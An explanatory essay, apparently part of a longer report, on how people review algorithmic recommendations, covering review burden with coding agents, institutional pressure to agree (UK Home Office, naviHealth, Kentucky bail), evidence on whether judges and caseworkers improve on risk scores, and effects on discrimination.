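Disagreeing with an agent also creates more to review. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking for a correction they had to check the whole result again, because the agent might have changed something else. If a reviewer sends back a share $s$ of all versions, each task needs an average of

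$$1 + s + s^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

reviews. A developer who needs 20 minutes per review and sends back half of all versions will spend 40 minutes on each task, while one who accepts everything will spend at most 20. The more critical reviewer therefore runs out of time sooner, with no form to fill in and no supervisor to persuade.

Over time, reviewers may also get worse at spotting mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that people who hand over more of their work lose practice in the skills they need to check it. The paper draws on broader research into automation and AI use and includes no new measurements of developers.

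Experienced Claude Code users, however, do not seem to lose interest in what the agent is doing. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a separate Anthropic study. The share of sessions in which users let the agent approve all its own actions rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had stopped approving each step and instead intervened when something looked wrong. Each interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but the researchers didn't plant errors, so we don't know how many problems these users missed.

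## What does it cost a reviewer to disagree?

Reviewers who have enough time may still accept an output they doubt. Judges in Kentucky could depart from a bail recommendation by saying two words on the phone, such as "flight risk", but the recommendation still changed many of their decisions. An organisation can make agreement the safer choice by asking for reasons only from reviewers who disagree, or by setting targets based on the algorithm's output. Supervisors who see the algorithm's score may judge staff against it, and when a case goes badly they may blame whoever departed from it.

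### Reasons for one answer only

The UK's Home Office, which runs immigration control, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that suggests what officials should do next with a migrant's case, including enforcement action. The Guardian, citing training manuals, reported in November 2024 that officials who reject a suggestion have to tick boxes and write an explanation, while those who agree can click "accept" without explaining why.

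The explanation may take only a minute or two to write, but it leaves a record. If the migrant later disappears, a manager can read why the official chose not to act, whereas an official who accepted the suggestion has written nothing to criticise.

The rule also limits what an auditor can learn. If officials accept 95 suggestions and reject five, the auditor can read the reasoning only for the five rejections, where the official clearly did not rubber-stamp the output. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which the campaign group filed with the UK data protection regulator in August 2025, argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Lawyers for migrants told Privacy International that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without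 giving reasons.

According to the newspaper Eastern Eye, the government replied that the tool makes the work more efficient and that an official reviews every recommendation. This doesn't really answer the complaint, which is about how carefully officials review. The Home Office has good reason to want an explanation when an official drops enforcement against one person and not another, but officials who go ahead with enforcement should also be able to explain why.

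The regulator does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC among the tools the immigration system was trialling or using.

### Targets tied to the output

Managers can penalise disagreement more directly by setting targets. naviHealth, a unit of the US insurer UnitedHealth, managed rehabilitation care for older patients and used an algorithm to predict how long each would need in a nursing home. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked losing their jobs.

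For one patient with a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. The target would be looser if managers applied it to an average. A case manager with 50 such patients, or 850 predicted days, would have 8.5 spare days to share among them. Three patients who each needed three more days would exceed that, unless others went home early.

UnitedHealth denied that it used the tool to decide coverage. It called the prediction a guide for families and care providers, and said that doctors applied Medicare's criteria when making any decision to refuse care. Patients' families sued. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The company has since dropped the naviHealth name.

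If STAT's account is accurate, the target penalised staff for departing from the prediction even when they were right to. Austria's performance targets, which counted only the computer's categories, were a milder version of this.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

It is usually hard to tell whether reviewers follow an algorithm because it informed them or because agreeing is safer. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) explains that a change in Kentucky's law made it possible to separate the two. After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge and describes the case, and the judge sets bail within a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, the officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using the same 12 questions, on topics such as past convictions and missed court dates. The officers told judges only whether the risk was low (up to 5),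 moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

In June 2011, House Bill 463 introduced a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. About 90% of cases fell into the two lower groups, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only about a third. A cut-off score of about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Lawmakers set it at 14, so the law recommended far more releases than judges had been granting.

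Judges could already hear the risk level before the law changed, so the recommendation added no new information about the defendant. Yet release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise in high-risk cases.

The law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, and some judges may not have asked for it before. Albright therefore compared defendants just either side of the cut-off, who scored 13 or 14. Before the law, those just below the cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely than those just above it to get release without money bail. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points, an increase of 6.2. A similar comparison at the border between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides, suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing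 for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got release without money bail, so the effect is a relative increase of 30–40%.

A simpler check is to look at people who were arrested for minor offences and had none of the risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing from being told that such a person is low risk, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

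Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, whereas a needless jailing stays hidden. After the law passed, a judge whose decision went wrong could point out that the legislature had recommended it. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

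The study is convincing evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but it did not measure blame. Judges may simply have been obeying the law. In the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) says that a court "shall order" the release of a defendant who poses a low risk, which is stronger than what most people would call a recommendation. The court still had to decide whether the risk was low, so a judge could reject the score. But a judge reading "shall" in a statute is under more pressure than a caseworker reading a suggestion on a screen.

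Evidence from elections fits the blame explanation better, because public scrutiny changes while the law stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive vote, and that their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. This is not conclusive, since a judge worried about voters might detain more high-risk defendants whatever the algorithm recommended.

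Nor did cover persuade everyone. The American Constitution Society (2018) found tremendous variation in how closely judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed such tools.

Lawmakers can also deliberately make disagreeing more work. Under the same Kentucky statute, most detainees earned $100 towards their bail for each day in jail, and a court had to give written reasons for refusing to release someone under this rule, but not for allowing it. The rule is one-sided like the Home Office's, but it favours release, so some critics of the Home Office might well approve of it.

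### A penalty for being wrong alone

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe the cost of deviating mathematically. Let $J$ be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, and $R$ the cost of releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime or miss court. A judge who wants to keep expected costs low should release a defendant if the probability of trouble, $p$, is low enough:

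$$p \leq \frac{J}{J + R}.$$

If releasing the wrong person is three times as bad as jailing the wrong person, the limit is 25%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail. A judge who releases the defendant anyway, and turns out to be wrong, faces an extra personal cost $D$, such as an inquiry or a hostile news story. The limit falls to

$$\frac{J}{J + R + D}.$$

With $J = 1$, $R = 3$ and $D = 2$, that is about 17%. A judge who puts the risk at 20% after weighing everything, including the algorithm's advice, will jail the defendant despite believing that release is the better decision. The judge may have reassuring information that the algorithm lacks, but the decision no longer reflects it.

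McLaughlin and Spiess give examples of where the cost $D$ might come from. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that the treatment did not depart from accepted practice, and a manager who hired a poor employee will find the decision harder to explain if a screening test had recommended against it. The cost often depends on the direction of the disagreement. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against the algorithm's advice may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a cancer could end up in court.

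In Kentucky the algorithm recommended release, and a judge who ignored it and jailed someone harmless would rarely be found out, so the penalty $D$ was probably small. In Albright's account, the recommendation instead gave judges cover by reducing $R$, because they could share the blame for a bad release. If $R$ falls from 3 to 2, the limit rises from 25% to 33%. Both the penalty and the cover make a judge more likely to do what the algorithm recommends.

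In this model the judge incurs $D$ only when the override turns out to be a mistake, so a judge who is certain that the defendant is harmless will still release them. But a reviewer who is right to override still has to spend time writing a justification, and can still be penalized under a target like the one STAT described.

McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that the reviewer has nothing to deviate from. In their model, a well-designed tool that does this performs at least as well as either the person or the algorithm alone. The result assumes that reviewers face no penalty when the tool gives no recommendation, and McLaughlin and Spiess did not test it on real reviewers.

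### Predictions for caseworkers in Fribourg

In an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers received a forecast with no recommendation attached, so they had nothing to override. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports the experiment, which covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014. After a first meeting, the caseworker recorded impressions of the client, such as motivation and the quality of job applications, and estimated how many days the client would take to find work. A statistical model combined these impressions with official records to estimate the same thing. Caseworkers then saw the model's prediction, on a coloured "barometer", for a random half of their clients.

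This was a second opinion in the strict sense, because caseworkers had already committed to an estimate. The employment service wanted caseworkers to spot clients at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early.

The model was very poor at predicting which clients would take longer to find work. Its predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. When the model predicted 100 more days for one client than for another, the first client took only about four days longer on average. When caseworkers' estimates differed by 100 days, the actual difference averaged 33 days. Caseworkers underestimated the time to find work by 82 days on average, and the model by 65, so the predictions did often push caseworkers in the right direction, though telling them to add two weeks to every estimate might have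 done the same.

Seeing a prediction made only a modest difference to what caseworkers believed. When they gave new estimates for 1,174 of the clients about three months later, their estimates had changed whether or not they had seen a prediction. This is a weak test, because by then they had learned a great deal from the clients themselves.

Their behaviour changed more, but in the opposite direction from what the service wanted. The table shows the effect of displaying the prediction, in percentage points, calculated from Arni and Körtner's regression estimates.

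| Predicted time to find work | Second meeting within 30 days | Left for a job within 3 months | Left for a job within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +5.9 | +6.6 | +5.0 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| More than 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Clients with short predictions got more early meetings and left unemployment sooner, although the differences at 12 months are not statistically significant. Their later earnings were no lower. Clients with long predictions, for whom the service had introduced the tool, got no extra meetings. Caseworkers did not significantly change how often they assigned programmes, how many applications they required or how often they imposed sanctions. Only one of the four measures changed significantly, so chance might explain some of the result, but the statistical evidence for the effect on meetings is fairly strong.

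The extra meetings went to clients whom the model had labelled as easy to place, but many of them probably were not, so this does not show that caseworkers moved their effort to the clients who needed it least. The predictions were so inaccurate that a short one was almost useless for judging a client's real prospects. Among clients whose caseworkers did not see the prediction, those with short predictions were no more likely to find work within three months than those with medium ones.

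### Does the prediction become a benchmark?

Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Normally, a supervisor who sees that a client has been unemployed for eight months cannot tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was difficult. If the file contains a prediction of 80 days, the supervisor is less likely to believe that the case was difficult. A prediction of 300 days would protect the caseworker.

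In their model, a caseworker expects a client to need $b$ days without extra help, and can shorten this by a share $e$ through extra effort. The supervisor allows a multiple $k$ of the predicted duration $p$. To stay within that limit, the caseworker needs

$$b(1 - e) \leq kp, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \geq 1 - \frac{kp}{b}.$$

Suppose $k = 1$ and the caseworker expects a client to be unemployed for 100 days. To match a prediction of 80 days, the caseworker would have to cut the client's unemployment by a fifth, which a few extra meetings might achieve. A prediction of 200 days would require no extra effort. If the caseworker expects 200 days and the prediction is 80, the required cut is 60%, and the caseworker may decide the case will look bad whatever happens. The model therefore implies that caseworkers make the most extra effort when the predicted duration is short and they also expect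 the client to find work quickly.

The data support some of this. Early meetings increased most, by about 13 points, when both estimates were short. Arni and Körtner also considered whether caseworkers preferred easy clients, a practice known as cream-skimming. Caseworkers who saw no prediction did not arrange more early meetings for clients they expected to place quickly, which counts against that explanation. Swiss employment offices also had reason to care about speed, because half of their performance score depended on how many days of benefits their clients drew. In a 2013 survey, 23% of caseworkers had written targets linked to the score, and supervisors discussed performance more informally with another 57%.

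But Arni and Körtner assume that supervisors looked at the predictions when judging caseworkers, and did not measure whether they did. They also have no record of anyone blaming a caseworker for missing a prediction. When the prediction was short, the model implies that meetings should have increased more if the caseworker expected a medium spell of unemployment than if they expected a long one, because the benchmark was easier to reach. Their estimates instead imply no increase for medium expectations and an increase of about six points for long ones. The groups are small and the estimates imprecise, so this mismatch doesn't refute the theory.

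The 13-point increase could also have a more ordinary explanation that doesn't involve fear of supervisors. Caseworkers who think a client is nearly ready for work, and then see a computer prediction that matches, may feel confident enough to arrange a quick follow-up and finish their work with that client. An employment service could test the two explanations by showing every prediction to the caseworker and only a random half to the supervisor. If the benchmark theory is right, the extra meetings should mostly disappear when the supervisor can't see the prediction.

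### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. She compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

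One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They made serious errors, but years of relying on automation had helped leave them unprepared. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' failure.

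An employment adviser who confirms a wrong category could end up in a similar position. The file names the adviser as the decision-maker but doesn't name the people who chose the model, the caseload and the targets. Disagreeing may not help, because an adviser who overrides the category and turns out to be wrong has even less protection.

If Albright is right, Kentucky is a counterexample, because the recommendation there shifted blame away from the judges. The difference may be that Kentucky's legislature had publicly told judges what to do, whereas an organisation that calls its algorithm a second opinion has said in advance that the decision is the reviewer's. Elish's examples are also accidents chosen to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often reviewers are blamed unfairly.

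Another objection is that reviewers often have some control, and holding them responsible gives them a reason to use it. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking at a mobile phone. They also criticised Uber for poor safety planning and for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors brought criminal charges only against the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's idea explains well why only the driver was charged, but the driver still had enough control to put down the phone and watch the road.

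## When reviewers do overrule the algorithm, are the outcomes better?

Reviewers with enough time and protection from blame can still do harm by overruling the algorithm in the wrong cases. In one large American city, 90% of bail judges did worse than the risk algorithm they overruled. In a Colorado county, by contrast, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when child protection workers could consult a risk score, although the workers didn't simply follow it. The judges and the child protection workers differed in how much information they had beyond what the algorithm used. The researchers also made different comparisons, which explains part of the apparent conflict.

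### How many overrides have to be right?

For a yes-or-no decision, let $e_0$ be the algorithm's error rate, $r$ the override rate, and $p$ the share of overrides that are right. Each right override removes an error and each wrong one creates an error, so the error rate after review is

$$e_1 = e_0 - rp + r(1-p) = e_0 - r(2p - 1).$$

Suppose an algorithm gets 150 of 1,000 cases wrong and reviewers override 100 of its decisions. If 70 of those overrides are right ($p = 0.7$), reviewers remove 70 errors and add 30, and the error rate falls from 15% to 11%. If only 40 are right ($p = 0.4$), they remove 40 errors and add 60, and the error rate rises to 17%.

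Random overrides would be right 15% of the time, so the reviewers with 40 right overrides are almost three times as good as chance at finding mistakes, but they still make the decisions worse. To break even, they would have to be more than three times as good as chance, or ten times as good if the algorithm were wrong in only 5% of cases.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. If missing an abused child is four times as bad as making a needless visit, overrides that send an investigator are worthwhile when more than one in five are right.

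An organisation can count its overrides, but it usually can't observe $p$ because of the selective labels problem. For example, a judge who jails a defendant against the algorithm's advice never learns how the defendant would have behaved if released.

### Bail judges who overruled a risk score

Much of the current case against human discretion goes back to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They trained an algorithm on several years of New York City bail cases to estimate what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. Because they couldn't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They started with the people lenient judges had released, let the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until it was jailing as many people as a strict judge, and compared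 the results. They estimated that the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people with no more missed dates.

The study is evidence that the New York judges predicted less well than this algorithm. But they never saw its predictions, so the study can't show what they would have done with its advice.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 judges who had an algorithm's advice, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. By law, judges could consider only those two risks, so the researchers had a clear measure of success. Judges generally decided from a written report before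 a hearing of less than five minutes, so the researchers could also read most of what the judges knew.

The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and judges released the defendant anyway in 54% of those. When it recommended release, they detained the defendant 12% of the time. In 1,000 cases, that is about 86 overrides towards release and 101 towards detention. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, so more than half of the overrides can't be checked against an outcome. Guessing at the missing outcomes doesn't help much, because the result depends on the guess. If none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and if all of them would have, no judge did.

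To narrow this range, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the rota assigned defendants to judges almost at random. For any given score, some judges released nearly everyone at or below it. The researchers looked at how misconduct varied with judges' release rates in that group, and extended the pattern to a judge who released all of them. This gave them the misconduct rate the algorithm would have had if it released exactly that group. They repeated this for many scores, then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Because the release rates match, a judge does worse than the algorithm only by choosing the wrong people to release, not by releasing more people.

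On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. With 83% of defendants released, that is about 20 more people missing court or facing a new arrest for every 1,000 cases. Nearly 70% of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random, but 10% did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the *Review of Economic Studies* version.

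The skilled judges were no more experienced than the others, and they overruled the algorithm about as often, at similar scores and for similar defendants. A court that monitored only override rates could not have distinguished the two groups. The only notable difference in background was that skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The judges' results seem to have depended on how they used facts that the algorithm left out, such as a defendant's address or an official's note that he might be a danger to someone. Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The skilled judges did better than their imitation, so the extra facts must have helped them. The other judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that they would have decided better without those facts.

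The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to officials' warnings. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

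Judges may care about things other than misconduct, or about some kinds of misconduct more than others. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, so differing priorities among kinds of misconduct probably don't explain them. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably who belongs to the top 10%, so a court that wanted to give discretion only to its best judges could not use this method to choose them.

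Research on other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. They also cite work by Finkelstein and colleagues showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

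### When the score was wrong

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what reviewers do with bad outputs. The county introduced a tool in August 2016 to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the child will be taken into care or reported again. If the predicted risk of being taken into care is high enough, investigation becomes "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report.

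For a time, the software wrongly read some of the records as zero, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. This was an accidental version of the planted-error test that the European Data Protection Supervisor suggests. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares the scores the workers saw with scores recalculated later, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

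Workers investigated 66% of the reports the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been justified, because more than half of the underscored families they investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

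These workers were not rubber-stamping. They could still look up the original records, which the fault had not affected, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who started later would do as well.

But a worker who ignored the score would also have "caught" these errors, and the score seems to have mattered little in some cases. Reports that deserved the mandatory label led to an investigation about equally often whether the displayed score was high or far too low. The investigation rate for such reports had risen from 58% before the launch to 71% after it, but if workers acted the same way without seeing the high score, it is hard to say how much of that rise the score caused.

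The study also defines an error as a difference from the score the tool should have displayed. It is therefore good evidence that people can guard against a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a properly working algorithm, which the bail judges mostly failed to do.

### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, comes closer to answering that question. It describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which of the latest reports to investigate. For a random half of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

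Grimon and Mills judged the results by hospital records, which neither the workers nor the algorithm's designers had used. They combined six kinds of visit that can point to abuse or neglect into an index of harm. Children whose teams had access to the score were 0.05 standard deviations lower on this index (p = 0.046). Admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The share of children with the worst records fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

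The teams achieved this while still investigating about 30% of reports. Children with high scores were no more likely to get a visit than before, but the teams got better at choosing among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. The children the teams decided not to visit suffered less harm afterwards.

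This is probably because of how the designers divided the work. The algorithm summarised a family's history with the agency but had no access to the new allegation, which the teams had just heard read aloud, so the teams could spend their time on what had changed. Their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and words such as "new" or "prior". Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, such as a homeless defendant's missing phone number, but this is much less useful for predicting what will happen than a teacher's account of a bruise.

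Other features may have helped. The teams had to decide unanimously, nobody penalised them for ignoring the score, and their training included examples of when to depart from it. The trial didn't vary any of these at random, so it can't show which ones mattered.

The trial compared workers who had a score with workers who didn't, so it tested whether the algorithm improves people's decisions. The usual question about human review is whether people improve the algorithm's decisions. Testing that would have required letting the algorithm decide some cases alone, which Colorado law ruled out.

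Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the best the algorithm could have done by itself. They imagined it investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Some children would have lost a visit that workers had chosen to make, and the researchers assumed that these children would have been no worse off. For children who would have gained a visit, they tried a range of possible benefits. Under realistic assumptions, workers who had the score still did slightly better than the algorithm's best case, but the difference was not statistically significant. Since the assumptions favoured the algorithm, this result is mildly encouraging for the workers.

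They also checked whether automatically investigating every child with the highest score, 20, would have helped. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but got no visit went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. With the tool, the figure was 0.1. The workers had already found most of the endangered children in this group, so making investigation compulsory would have added little.

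A newer trial also found benefits, but apparently for a different reason. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a 14-month trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 children and gave supervisors risk scores for some of them, chosen at random. When supervisors had the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Fewer reports could mean less abuse, but moving a child to a new home may also change who can report it. In Colorado, hospital visits for harm fell significantly but later reports did not, so reports may be a poor guide to how children are doing.

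### Did risk scores improve court decisions?

Reformers hoped that risk scores would make judges more consistent and lead them to jail only the most dangerous people, according to the American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018). Judges in Kentucky and Virginia did change their decisions, but mostly without the results reformers had hoped for.

Kentucky's 2011 law led judges to grant release without money bail more often, perhaps partly because it protected them from blame. Megan Stevenson studied the effects in more than a million cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The number of people who got out of jail before trial rose only a little, presumably because many of them would have paid their bail anyway. Judges gradually returned to their old habits over the next few years. Even with the risk scores, missed court dates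 and crime by people awaiting trial rose slightly, as one would expect when more people are free.

Virginia abolished parole in 1994. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, the state adopted risk assessment so that it could imprison fewer nonviolent offenders and make room for violent ones serving longer terms. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In the 2019 version of the paper, they add that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

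Part of the reason is that Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the algorithm rated as high risk because young people reoffend more. Judged by reoffending alone, these overrides were mistakes. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same act. A sentencing judge is allowed to consider blame as well as risk, so it isn't clear that the judges were wrong to overrule the algorithm. This problem hardly arises in the bail study, because the law there allowed judges only one aim.

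Caseworkers can face the same conflict. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes homelessness services in St. Louis, where the official policy gives scarce housing to the household in greatest need, but staff answer for how many households stay housed. A caseworker may depart from the policy to help a family that would benefit more. Overrides were most common on Mondays, early in the financial year, and when places had just become free. This timing suggests that caseworkers weren't only correcting mistakes, though Pokharel and colleagues note that staffing and intake schedules could also produce the pattern.

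The cleanest court evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and criminal record. One judge saw the score in a random half of nearly 1,900 cases. Seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to defendants' later behaviour. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the framework described earlier to this trial and found that the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly because following it would have meant imposing cash bail where it wasn't needed.

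The table's middle column shows whether the algorithm helps people, and the right-hand column shows whether people improve on the algorithm, two comparisons that people often confuse.

| Study | People with the algorithm, compared with people alone | People with the algorithm, compared with the algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues, bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Not measured | Worse for 90% of judges |
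| *Better Together?*, child protection in Colorado | Better | No significant difference from the algorithm's best case |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues, bail in Wisconsin | No detectable difference | Better |
| Stevenson and Doleac, sentencing in Virginia | No detectable gain in safety or imprisonment | Simulated only |

The two bail studies reach different conclusions about whether judges improve on the algorithm, for several possible reasons. Wisconsin's trial had only one judge, who might have been comparable to the skilled 10% of judges in the other study. The studies also used different algorithms and different tests. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's recommendations as they stood, including how strict they were. An algorithm that ranks people well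 can still recommend bail for too many of them, so it could do better than judges on the first test and worse on the second.

### Does review reduce discrimination?

Officials often defend human review as a protection against biased algorithms. Reviewers could correct unfair treatment of a group if they notice it, but they could also bring their own prejudices into the decisions.

The best evidence that reviewers help comes from Allegheny County. Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of hotline decisions and interviewed the workers. The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was 9 percentage points with workers deciding, and would have been 20 if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's weaknesses, such as its reliance on a family's past contact with public services. Whether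 the smaller gap is fairer depends on which children were in danger, and the algorithm-only figure is hypothetical.

Colorado's results are similar but rest on small numbers. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child, while teams with the tool investigated both at about the same rate. The sample had 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Following the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers chose to investigate, so the workers and the algorithm each seem to have offset a bias in the other. The tool also appeared to narrow gaps in children's health, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported them as significant because of an error in how the statistical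 software combined the results.

The evidence from Kentucky is more concerning. In an earlier paper on the state's bail law, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, Albright found that the racial gap in jailing grew after judges started getting recommendations. Judges in whiter counties were more likely to follow advice to release people, and judges were more likely to overrule that advice when a low-risk or moderate-risk defendant was Black. The overall effect is in dispute, because Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for regional differences in trends. But the overrides would be troubling even if other changes cancelled out their effect on the racial gap, because they denied Black defendants a benefit that the algorithm had recommended.

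Experiments can test this directly because researchers control what people see. Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, with or without a risk score. People who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. The participants were online workers rather than judges, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail.

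Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands about decisions on teachers' contracts. In one, with 904 members of the public, people were more inclined to follow negative advice about a teacher when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The effect was the same whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. The civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination, or they may be better than the public at avoiding this bias.

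In a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose job candidates or loan applicants with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their review did not prevent biased advice from leading to biased decisions. The fair system led to less gender bias, but participants' own preferences still affected whom they chose.

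These professionals did overrule the AI, so they weren't rubber-stamping in the sense of approving everything, but their overrides had little to do with whether the system discriminated. That isn't surprising, because someone who reviews a single application can't easily tell that a system is rejecting too many women. Each rejection may look reasonable by itself. The Allegheny workers may have done better because they knew in advance where their tool was weak and dealt with it every day.

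In interviews after the European experiment, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override. An employer that relies on reviewers to catch discrimination would at least have to tell them that this is part of their job.

### People and AI together across many experiments

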